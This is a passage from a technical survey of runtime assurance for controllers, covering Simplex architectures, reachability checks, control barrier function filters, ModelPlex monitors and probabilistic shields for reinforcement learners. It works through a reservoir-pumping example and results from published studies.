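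A state is recoverable if the backup controller, taking over there, would keep the system safe forever. The decision module ensures that the current state is always recoverable. A condition that holds throughout the run like this is called an invariant. When the main controller proposes an action, the module uses the world model to work out every state the action could lead to. If all of them are recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

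The proof is by induction over steps. The system must start in a recoverable state. Suppose the state at some step is recoverable. If the module accepts the main controller's action, the next state is also recoverable, because the module checked every state the action could lead to. If the module rejects the action, the backup controller acts instead. It would keep the system safe forever from the current state, so it would also do so from the next state, which makes that state recoverable too. Every state the system reaches is therefore recoverable, and since every recoverable state is safe, the system never fails.

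This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its actions, so it holds even if that controller is faulty or hostile. But it assumes the main controller can't interfere with the other two components. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software or stop it from running on time. This requirement is especially important when the main controller is a capable AI.

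The backup controller doesn't have to do the main controller's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. In a self-driving car, it might only be able to pull over and stop.

### Black-box Simplex

The original architecture needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe from every state in a large region, which can be difficult for anything with complicated dynamics. For runtime verification, Dalrymple pointed to a variant called black-box Simplex, which moves that proof to run time. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, describe a version where neither controller needs to be correct. Each step goes as follows:

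1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to make a complete plan.
3. The decision module simulates the plan or, if there are disturbances, computes every state that the plan might lead to. It accepts the plan only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever.
4. An accepted plan replaces the one in storage. The module then carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan, unless it is the only one left.

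The invariant is now that the stored plan is safe from the current state. It still holds after the module replaces one safe plan with another or carries out a safe plan's first command. If the check fails or runs out of time, the module continues with the old plan. The designer only has to supply one safe initial plan, such as "stay where you are" for robots at rest.

A module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Sheikhi and colleagues prove a second one, which they call transparency. It guarantees that the main controller stays in charge throughout, provided that its commands always leave a safe plan available, that the backup controller finds such a plan whenever one exists, and that the module accepts every safe plan.

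In simulated tests of the design, robots start on a circle and must each cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of one another. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, which sometimes produces bad plans. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller produced paths that crossed at step 11, and the stored plan separated the robots safely. In a run with twelve, the module fell back on the stored plan ten times. All twelve robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

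In the other experiment, simulated F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle from all sides. The backup controller used neural networks based on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, which was built for encounters between two aircraft. Used alone, the networks allowed a collision. With the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed in a pattern like a roundabout and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

The robots' check can miss two robots passing too close to each other. After a plan ends, the robots coast in straight lines, and the module tests whether the paths ahead of any two robots cross. A fast robot could pass half a unit behind one that is barely moving without crossing the slower robot's path. This is unlikely because the backup controller sends the robots outwards, but the safety theorem has to hold in every case. The module could catch these cases by computing the closest approach of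 each pair.

### Strong pumping as the backup

The robots' plans are either safe or unsafe, but no plan for the reservoir is completely safe, since even strong pumping can fail. Dalrymple's description of black-box Simplex allows for this by requiring only that the backup controller be "very likely" to recover.

Suppose the main controller always chooses cheap pumping, the backup controller pumps strongly, and the module accepts a backup risk of at most 1%. The certificate (1/4)ˣ bounds the backup's risk at 0.39% from level 4 and 1.56% from level 3. Cheap pumping can lower the water by one level, so the module may allow it only at level 5 and above.

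Suppose also that the first switch is permanent. Starting from level 5, the water falls to level 4 before reaching level 10 in 63.5% of runs. The backup controller then takes over and fails in 0.39% of those runs, so the total failure rate is 0.635 × 0.39% ≈ 0.25%, compared with 11.6% for cheap pumping alone. The drawback is that the town must use strong pumping for the rest of those runs.

The proved failure bound of 0.39% holds for any main controller. The backup controller takes over at level 4, before the main controller can empty the reservoir, and from there the backup fails at most 0.39% of the time.

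A designer could save more money by letting cheap pumping resume whenever the water is back at level 5, but the failure rate then rises to 0.51%, which is above the proved bound. The water falls to level 4 an average of 1.73 times per run. Each time, there is a 1 in 341 chance that the reservoir empties before the backup controller brings the water back to level 5, and 1.73/341 is 0.51%. Every decision still meets the 1% rule, but the rule doesn't limit how many times this risk occurs in a run.

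Suppose a worse main controller switches the pumps off whenever it is in charge, which always lowers the water by one level. If the switch to the backup is permanent, the reservoir still runs dry only 0.39% of the time. If the main controller regains control at level 5, the water moves back and forth between levels 5 and 4, with a 1 in 341 chance of running dry each time, so the reservoir is certain to run dry eventually.

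The induction therefore works only if the backup controller is certain to succeed, because only then can the guarantee pass unchanged from step to step. If the backup controller succeeds with a probability of, say, 99%, it uses up some of the permitted risk each time it takes over and hands back control.

One remedy is a risk budget. If the module returns control twice and makes the third switch permanent, the total risk is at most 2/341 + 1/256 ≈ 0.98% for any main controller. The designer could instead seek a certificate for the whole switched system, but that would require a proof about the main controller, which the architecture was meant to avoid.

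### Computing reachable sets

For the reservoir, the module only has to compare a value with 5. For most systems, it has to compute where an action or a plan could lead, and finish before the next action is due.

The exact set of reachable states is usually too hard to compute, so the module uses an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state. If this set is too large, the module rejects some safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one. The excess can build up from step to step, which engineers call the wrapping effect. For example, if a square of possible positions turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. After ten such turns, with a new box drawn each time, the computed region is 1,024 times as large as the true one, which hasn't grown.

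A runtime verifier can meet its deadline by first computing a rough over-approximation of the reachable states, then refining it for as long as time allows. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) uses such an algorithm on embedded processors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses a similar computation to switch a vehicle to its safety controller if the positions the vehicle might reach overlap an obstacle or the positions another vehicle might reach.

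Engineers can also do the heavy computation before deployment. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did this for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. They divided the robot's possible errors in position and heading into cells. For each cell and each range of path curvature, they used a program to try to prove that the backup controller would bring the robot back close to the path without breaking the one-metre limit. As the robot moves, the decision module estimates the curvature ahead and looks up whether the predicted next state lies in a cell proved for that curvature.

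On the physical robot, the decision module protected a main controller that had learned by imitation. The module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The proof depends on the curvature estimate and on how well the model predicts the robot's movement. Looking one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the model's own equations. For more realistic dynamics, Jäger and colleagues had to find the prediction horizon by simulation, so the guarantee for the real robot rests partly on testing.

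*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) applies the same division of labour to neural certificates, verifying them while the system runs. This could help when a certificate is too hard to verify over the whole state space in advance.

### Control barrier functions as filters

With a control barrier function h, the system can correct an action slightly instead of rejecting it. The corrected action only has to keep h from decreasing too quickly.

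For the car approaching a wall, let h be the distance to the wall minus the distance it needs to stop. At speed v, the stopping distance is v²/16 metres. Requiring h′ ≥ −½h limits the acceleration to at most

8 (h/(2v) − 1) m/s².

When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 65 metres from the wall, h is 40 and the limit is 0, so the car may keep its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more at 45 metres, and at the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. The filter passes on the main controller's command if the command meets the limit, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. A Simplex system with the same brakes would let the car continue at 20 m/s until about 25 metres and then brake fully.

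With several actuators, finding the smallest change is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A general solver may need an unpredictable number of steps, and if it fails, it is unclear whether a safe action exists. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) solves both problems for one safety constraint and n actuators with fixed limits. Its algorithm passes through at most 2n breakpoints to reach the exact answer, and a simple condition determines whether a safe action exists. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the filtered action, so no solver is needed.

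These filters can be very fast. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) ran one on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The longest computation took 28.04 microseconds. They also trained an approximation to save more time, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. If the designer of the car's filter had used only the distance to the wall, the filter might have required harder braking than the car is capable of. Some engineers now train a neural network to serve as h, which weakens the guarantee unless they verify the network. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) measures the network's accuracy but does not prove it, and lets the deployed filter break the safety constraint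 at a penalty. This keeps the filter from getting stuck, but it means the constraint doesn't guarantee safety.

### Needless switching

The formula for the car works because it includes a backup manoeuvre, full braking. Backup control barrier functions generalise this by simulating the backup controller from the current state and using the smallest safety margin along the simulated path as h. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two others that switch completely from the main controller to the backup. Model predictive shielding lets the main controller run for one more time step if the backup could safely take over afterwards. The gatekeeper algorithm, which is separate from Dalrymple's workflow of the same name, looks for the longest time the main controller could run before a safe switch.

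The difference matters because the backup may be unsafe now but safe later. In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller moved the robot into a pocket in the wall, or kept it in place if it had reached its goal. With the first two methods, the robot kept retreating and never arrived. With gatekeeper, it hid once, then set off for the goal, since it could safely stop there. Gatekeeper passed on the main controller's commands unchanged 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for model predictive shielding and 28.8% for the backup barrier function. On a simulated motorway, the figures were 100%, 67.5% and 60.8% respectively.

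Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the main controller in every state where model predictive shielding does. But gatekeeper has to predict the main controller's behaviour for several seconds, up to ten in the hallway, whereas black-box Simplex needs only the next command. This prediction may be difficult if the main controller is a neural network that reacts to camera images. Agrawal and Panagou (2025) explain in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* that the algorithm keeps a committed trajectory and replaces it only with another that it has verified, much like the stored plan in black-box Simplex.

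| Source | Check | System | Computing time | Time between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikhi and colleagues | Reachable sets | Seven simulated robots | 1.5–2 ms | 300 ms |
| Jäger and colleagues | Stored recovery regions | Delivery robot | 0.028 ms average, 4.13 ms worst | More than 41 ms |
| Wabersich and colleagues | Barrier function | Electric motor | 0.028 ms worst | 0.15 ms |
| Kim and colleagues | Backup barrier function | Simulated robot; simulated car | 10.3 ms; 27.9 ms average | 100 ms; 50 ms |
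| Kim and colleagues | Model predictive shielding | Simulated robot; simulated car | 1.3 ms; 2.6 ms average | 100 ms; 50 ms |
| Kim and colleagues | gatekeeper, run in parallel | Simulated robot; simulated car | 1.3 ms; 3.0 ms average | 100 ms; 50 ms |

Sheikhi and colleagues had a different problem with needless switching. When robots got too close, the decision module made all of them follow the stored plan, even those in no danger. With many robots, the system switched back and forth endlessly, and in repeated runs with 13 or more, no robot reached its target. They then let the module switch only some robots to the stored plan and check that combination before using it. The success rate rose from 0 to 94% for 13 robots and to 59% for 16. This takes extra computing time, because the module may have to check several combinations.

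Frequent switching also wears out equipment. Jäger and colleagues reduce it through hysteresis: they return control only when the robot is well inside a region around the path, so that a small disturbance doesn't immediately trigger another switch. In the reservoir, returning control at level 7 instead of level 5 would make repeated switches rarer, but it would not restore the 0.39% bound without a limit on the number of switches.

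### ModelPlex monitors

The check may contain mistakes, especially if someone programs it by hand from a proof. ModelPlex avoids this by deriving the check automatically. It is part of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

Engineers first prove that a control envelope is safe. An envelope is a rule that permits a range of actions without choosing between them. ModelPlex then derives a formula that compares the values before and after a decision. For the reservoir, with cheap pumping permitted from level 5, the formula would be

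(new setting = strong) or (new setting = cheap and level ≥ 5).

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) defines the formula as correct if, whenever it is true, the verified envelope could have made the same decision as the controller. The safety proof therefore applies to any controller whose decisions satisfy the formula. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses this to connect a verified envelope to a neural network that drives on a highway.

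The formulas contain only arithmetic, comparisons and simple logic, as *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, so the program can evaluate them without search or simulation. The original proof is the difficult part and may need an expert. ModelPlex can also produce model monitors, which raise an alarm when the physical system behaves differently from the world model.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows why it matters that a monitor catches a bad decision before it reaches the actuators. The fallback controller can then replace the decision before it does any harm. Once the decision has had a physical effect, recovery may no longer be possible.

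### Missing backups, late checks and bad sensors

The induction has to start from a recoverable state, and some systems have none. If a drought meant that strong pumping raised the water with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, the backup controller would fail 88% of the time from level 5 and 34% of the time even from level 9. No switching rule could then meet a 1% limit on failure. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that a car can pull over, a drone can land, and aircraft can fly in separate circles until a human steps in. An equivalent is harder to find for an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment.

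In black-box Simplex, a check that misses its deadline does no harm as long as the stored plan is still valid, but if checks are often late, the system will spend most of its time on the backup. In a design without a stored plan, a late answer may be as bad as a wrong one. Average computing times are therefore weak evidence that a check will meet its deadline, and even a measured maximum covers only the timed runs. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026), which presents a fast way to evaluate neural barrier functions, notes that its timings leave out sensing, communication and actuation. Proving a worst-case time would require analysing the program on the actual hardware.

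Sensor errors can break the invariant without anyone noticing. If the reservoir's gauge reads one level too high, the module allows cheap pumping at true level 4, and the water may fall to level 3, where the backup controller's risk is 1.56%. If the engineers know the gauge may be wrong by one level, they can allow cheap pumping only when it reads 6 or higher. This restores the 1% limit, but the town pays for more strong pumping.

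For moving systems, the module has to track a set of possible states. Sheikhi and colleagues did this for errors in the robots' position and velocity, and found that the set grows over time because a fixed plan cannot correct those errors. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) provides a similar guarantee for barrier filters when the state is only estimated and the actuators have limits.

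Such methods need a known limit on the error, which is hard to set for a camera system that may miss a pedestrian entirely. A backup controller that uses the same camera system will make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the architecture to perception by pairing a learned perception system with a safety component and letting the two share information.

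## Probabilistic shields that restrict a learner's actions

A runtime verifier usually guards a controller that has finished training. A reinforcement learner can cause accidents during training, because it finds out what its actions do by trying them. On a real reservoir, it might learn that cheap pumping is risky at level 1 by leaving the town without water. A shield reduces this danger by removing risky actions from the learner's choices, during training and afterwards. It needs no backup controller, because the learner picks another of its own actions.

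### Shields that tolerate no risk

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield enforces a requirement written in temporal logic, such as keeping at least one litre in a water tank or keeping a valve open for at least three seconds once it has opened. The designer supplies a coarse, finite-state model that allows for everything the real environment might do. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome. It starts with all the safe states, removes any state where every action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The system can stay safe forever from any state that remains, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep it in the set.

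The designer can place this shield before the learner, to supply a list of allowed actions, or after the learner, to replace a forbidden action with an allowed one. Either way, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works. The shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if a violation could follow.

When outcomes are random, almost any action could lead to a violation. In the reservoir, the algorithm first removes level 1, because either pump setting can fail there and empty the tank. Level 2 can lead to level 1, so the algorithm removes that next, and so on up to level 9. The learner starts at level 5, so the shield leaves it no allowed action.

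*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version that allows only the actions with the lowest achievable probability of failure. In the reservoir, this shield allows only strong pumping at every level, so the learner has nothing left to learn. In one of the paper's tests, on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, the shield allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent that optimized only for reward.

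### The probabilistic shield as an algorithm

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, let the learner take actions that carry some risk. Their main example was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The method has five steps:

1. Watch the ghosts in small mazes and count how often each one takes each turning, given roughly where the player is. The counts become probabilities.
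2. Build a Markov decision process of the safety-relevant behaviour. It contains everyone's position and whose turn it is, but leaves out the dots, which affect only the score. For one maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹².
3. For each action in each state, compute the least achievable probability of a violation afterwards, assuming the safest possible decisions from then on. A probabilistic model checker called Storm does this.
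4. Compare these probabilities with a threshold and keep the actions that pass.
5. Let the learner play the full game, choosing freely among the actions that remain.

Write v(x, a) for the probability that step 3 gives for action a in state x, and v*(x) for the lowest such probability in that state. Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1, and keep action a if

δ · v(x, a) ≤ v*(x).

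The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. When δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. It always allows the safest action, so the learner always has at least one action available.

An absolute threshold λ is the same in every state. The shield keeps action a if

v(x, a) ≤ λ.

In a dangerous state, every action may fail the shield's test. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use an absolute threshold and, when that happens, allow any action whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest.

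Jansen and colleagues tested the relative rule over the first 300 training games in each of four mazes, looking ten steps ahead.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, unshielded | Average score, shielded | Games won, unshielded | Games won, shielded | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
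| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

They also simulated forklifts in a warehouse. Shielding one forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its rate of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

These are large improvements for a learner that had barely started training, but they are far from a safety guarantee. Even in the smallest maze, the ghost caught the player in 16% of games. With three or four ghosts, a ten-step look-ahead was too short to stop the player being surrounded. Jansen and colleagues also loosen the threshold whenever the learner stops making progress, which avoids stalemates but allows riskier actions.

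### How small permitted risks add up

In the reservoir, the safest decision is always to pump strongly. The least achievable failure probability is very nearly (1/4)ˣ after choosing strong pumping at level x. After choosing cheap pumping, it is

0.6 (1/4)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 (1/4)ˣ⁻¹ = 1.75 (1/4)ˣ.

| Level | Strong pumping | Cheap pumping |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.68% |
| 3 | 1.56% | 2.73% |
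| 2 | 6.25% | 10.94% |
| 1 | 25% | 43.75% |

An absolute threshold of 1% therefore allows cheap pumping at level 4 and above. At levels 1 to 3, neither setting meets the threshold, so the shield falls back on strong pumping. If the learner pumps cheaply whenever the shield allows it, the reservoir runs dry in 1.33% of runs that start at level 5, although no cheap action carries a risk above 0.68%.

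This is because each value in the table assumes strong pumping from the next step on, whereas the learner keeps pumping cheaply. Each decision to pump cheaply at level 4 adds 0.29 percentage points to the lowest achievable risk. The water is at level 4 an average of 2.8 times per run, so these decisions alone add 0.83 points.

A relative threshold does worse here. Cheap pumping is about 1.75 times as risky as strong pumping at almost every level, so a threshold of δ = 0.4, which permits up to 2.5 times the risk, allows it everywhere. The failure rate is then 11.6%, the same as with no shield. The rule treats level 1, where cheap pumping adds almost 19 percentage points of risk, the same as level 8, where it adds about 0.001.

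A stricter δ can even have the opposite of the intended effect. The ratio is slightly larger near the top because level 10 ends the task, and it is exactly 2 at level 9. A shield with δ = 0.53 therefore blocks cheap pumping at level 9 and allows it everywhere below. The rule also fails when some action carries no risk, because v*(x) is then 0 and any δ above 0 blocks every action with even a tiny risk. This happened in the benchmarks of Heck and colleagues.

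Jansen and colleagues knew that a series of bad choices could defeat their shield. As a remedy, they describe computing each action's risk assuming the worst decisions follow, then applying an absolute threshold. This bounds the total risk but can leave the learner with no allowed action. In the reservoir, even strong pumping at level 5 has a risk of 9.4% if cheap pumping follows forever. With a threshold of 1%, the shield blocks every action at levels below 9.

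A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can also miss risks. Brorholt and colleagues tested an agent that chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but may end in an accident. With shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead, the final policy took the higher-reward road and had an accident in 40.1% of runs, the same rate as without a shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, the agent chose the safe road and the accident rate fell to zero.

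Looking further ahead usually reduces the reward. In another test, an agent collects points near a gravity well. Extending the look-ahead from 6 steps to 200 cut crashes from 47.1% to 1.5% of runs, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

### Risk budgets carried in the state

The absolute threshold does not depend on what has already happened in a run. If the reservoir's total failure rate is limited to 1%, allowing cheap pumping only from level 5 up is too cautious, because the rate is then only 0.51%, but allowing it from level 4 up raises the rate to 1.33%. A shield could instead allow cheap pumping at level 4 on the first three visits only, just as a runtime verifier can limit how often it hands back control. The total failure rate would then be at most 0.95%, whatever the learner does.

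Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this by attaching a risk budget to the state. The budget at the start is the permitted probability of failure. Whenever the learner chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each state that might come next, under two rules:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current budget.
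- No state may receive a budget below its own least achievable failure probability.

Suppose the reservoir starts at level 5 with a budget of 1%. The learner can pump cheaply and assign 2.2% to level 4 and 0.2% to level 6, because 0.4 × 2.2% + 0.6 × 0.2% = 1%. If the water falls to level 4, the learner can pump cheaply again by assigning 5.2% to level 3 and 0.2% to level 5. At level 3 it can still pump cheaply, because 5.2% exceeds the required minimum of 2.73%. If the water instead rises from level 4 to level 5, the 0.2% budget only just covers the 0.17% that cheap pumping requires there. The learner can thus choose where to take more risk, but a larger budget for one level leaves less for the other.

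The two rules make the budget a supermartingale certificate because they ensure that its expected value never rises and that it is at least 1 in any unsafe state, where failure is already certain. The probability of ever failing is therefore at most the initial budget. The proof does not depend on how well the learner has been trained, so this bound holds from the first training run.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if the least achievable failure probabilities are exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all the policies that meet the limit. In practice, a computer has to approximate these probabilities. The usual method, value iteration, approaches them from below, which would make the shield unsound, so the researchers use a variant that also gives upper bounds.

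The researchers trained agents with PPO, a common learning algorithm, on tasks that included a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agents stayed within their limits of 0.1% to 5% throughout training. They also earned more reward than agents trained with two established methods that learn to respect a constraint. They learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents on most tasks, and much more slowly when the quickest route led through lava.

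The limit on the probability of an accident applies to each run separately, so a 1% limit still permits an average of five accidents in 500 training games. That would be unacceptable for a town's only reservoir, so engineers would have to train the learner in simulation or choose a far lower limit.

### Why a shield cannot be both safe and minimally restrictive

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield guarantees safety and never interferes with a safe controller. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can do both when the permitted failure probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

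A small example shows the difficulty. A delivery robot enters the left or right corridor, depending on a fair coin flip. Each corridor has a safe lane and a fast lane, and the fast lane always ends in a crash. The robot is allowed to crash at most 50% of the time. It meets this limit if it takes the fast lane only on the left or only on the right, but if it takes the fast lane on both sides, it crashes every time.

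When a robot on the left heads for the fast lane, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. Blocking it would interfere with a controller that might be safe, but allowing the move means allowing it on the right too, by the same reasoning, so a robot that always takes the fast lane is never blocked. Risk budgets avoid this problem because the learner must divide its 50% budget between the corridors before the coin lands. A shield for an existing controller isn't given this division, so it has to rely on an assumption about the paths it doesn't observe.

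Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the controller takes as little risk as possible on every path except the current one, and blocks risky actions only when the current path's risk alone exceeds the limit. It never interferes with a safe controller, but it can fail to stop an unsafe one. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the controller takes as much risk as possible on the other paths. This makes it safe, but in their tests it allowed no more than the shield that permits only the safest actions.

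Their best solution is a "saturated" shield, which is safe but could not allow any more controllers without becoming unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows the fast lane only on the left and another only on the right. An algorithm approaches such a shield by starting with one that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of decisions the controller proposed and permits each one if the worst controller the shield would then allow still meets the limit.

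The algorithm can also work while the controller is in use, as long as it updates the shield only between runs. If it updated during a run, it could approve the fast lane on the left whenever the robot was on the left, and on the right whenever the robot was on the right. Each shield would be safe on its own, but the robot would always crash.

In a battery-management task, an unshielded agent failed 47.9% of the time. With a 5% limit on failures, a threshold shield of the older kind allowed nearly every action and left the failure rate unchanged. The shield that Heck and colleagues built from a log allowed 84.8% of actions and kept failures to 5.0%.

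The older kind of shield sometimes does better. In a drone task with a limit of 20%, it allowed 91.5% of actions with a failure rate of 13.9%, whereas the new shields allowed about 74%. But nobody could have relied on that result in advance. The new shields are also fast enough for many uses, as they answered at least 700 queries per second and used less than 500 MB of memory.

### Logic shields that train the learner

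A shield that only accepts or rejects actions can disrupt a learner's training. Many algorithms adjust a neural network using the probability the network assigned to each action. If a shield changes those probabilities afterwards, the adjustment is wrong, and the learner may settle on a poor policy even when the shield has perfect information.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, solve this by making the shield a differentiable part of the policy. Let π(a) be the probability with which the learner's network would choose action a in the current state, and P(safe | a) the probability that the action is safe. The shielded policy is

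π⁺(a) = π(a) · P(safe | a) / P(safe),

where P(safe) is the average of P(safe | a) over the network's choices. Actions that are safer than average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

The shielded policy is at least as safe as the original. Let S be P(safe | a) for an action a chosen by the network. The original policy is safe with probability E[S], and the shielded policy is safe with probability E[S²]/E[S]. The second probability is at least as large because E[S²] ≥ (E[S])².

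The safety probabilities come from a program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities attached. A rule might give a car that accelerates towards an obstacle a 0.9 probability of crashing. If a camera system puts the probability of an obstacle at 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. ProbLog compiles the rules into an arithmetic circuit, so gradients can flow back into the network. These gradients carry information about the safety of every available action, including those the learner didn't take. Training also adds a penalty of −log P(safe) for the shielded policy, because reweighting alone could still encourage actions that are rewarding but only fairly safe.

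Across three simulated tasks, Yang and colleagues' shield led to about half as many violations as using no shield and about a quarter fewer than using a shield that rejects actions. The rewards were the same or slightly higher. In a car-racing task, the shield that rejects actions caused 18% more violations than no shield because its sensors didn't capture the car's momentum.

Halving violations is useful, but the method puts no limit on how many remain, and its effect can be small. In the reservoir example, suppose the network chooses cheap pumping 90% of the time at level 1, and the shield looks one step ahead. Then P(safe) is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62. The shielded policy chooses cheap pumping 87% of the time, and the risk of running dry at the next step falls only from 38% to 37.4%. From level 2 up, a single step cannot empty the reservoir, so the shield has no effect.

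Looking further ahead helps, but the cost rises steeply. Yang and colleagues measured it on their own version of Pac-Man:

| Steps ahead | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not measured |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the growing circuit by training a second network. This network learns from the one-step safety signals to estimate the probability that an option, a course of action lasting several steps, will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer than the one-step shield did, with the same task performance. However, the long-term estimate is learned and not guaranteed to be correct.

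Dalrymple anticipated this difficulty in the Safeguarded AI thesis. He wanted a differentiable verifier, so that the learner could train through it, but doubted that one could also be sound and fast enough for real-time use in a nontrivial world model. He suggested that existing shields might still be useful for reward shaping (adding rewards that steer the learner), alongside other kinds of verification.

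So far the evidence supports his doubt. Yang and colleagues' shield is differentiable and fast for one step, but it does not soundly bound total risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield is sound but not differentiable. Their work suggests, however, that differentiability matters less than Dalrymple supposed. They build the shield into the environment, so the learner observes the budget and divides it as part of each action. An ordinary learning algorithm can then adapt to the shield without gradients through it. Computing sound risk values for a rich world model remains hard.

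### State explosion

Building a shield requires computing the lowest achievable risk for every state that might occur, so the work grows exponentially, as it does for a verifier that divides the state space into cells. Ten reservoirs have about 26 billion combinations of levels and, with two pump settings each, 1,024 joint actions.

Jansen and colleagues handled 10¹² states without building the whole model. They computed the shield separately for each decision, ignored ghosts too far away to arrive within ten steps, and analysed each remaining ghost on its own. The largest maze took 269,426 model-checking runs on models of around a million states. The approach worked because danger in Pac-Man is local and near in time. In an electricity grid, a fault can spread across the network within seconds, so it may not be safe to ignore distant parts. Shielding is harder still for agents built on language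 models, because nobody can list all their possible actions.

### Learned probabilities

In most applications, engineers don't know the exact probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues assume that engineers know only which transitions are possible, and estimate the probabilities while the learner explores. Each estimate is a range that narrows as data accumulate. A robust shield uses the worst value in the range and an optimistic one uses the best. For example, if the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

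The reservoir example shows roughly how much data a robust shield needs. Suppose engineers have observed each pump setting 1,000 times and seen the water rise in 80% of cases with one and 60% with the other. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then gives a range of about ±4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a threshold of 1%, a robust shield would allow cheap pumping only at level 5 or above. The shield would need about 5,800 observations of each setting to allow it at level 4.

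In the gravity-well task, the final policy without a shield crashed in 99.2% of runs. A robust shield with learned probabilities cut this to 4.0%, slightly below the 4.5% with a shield given the true probabilities. But the average reward was 8.3 instead of 19.9, because the learned shield blocked many actions that were safe but untested.

Robust shields were not always safer. In an aircraft task with a 5% threshold, the final policy was unsafe 8.3% of the time. The learner had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it there because routes with less data looked riskier. To encourage exploration, Brorholt and colleagues let the learner pick a random action at 5% of steps, including actions that the shield blocks. This improves the shield in the long run but leaves the learner unprotected at those steps.

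*ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment. It includes a risk budget in the state and uses a learned estimate of each action's risk. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and the theory covers only deterministic environments.

### Several agents and hidden states

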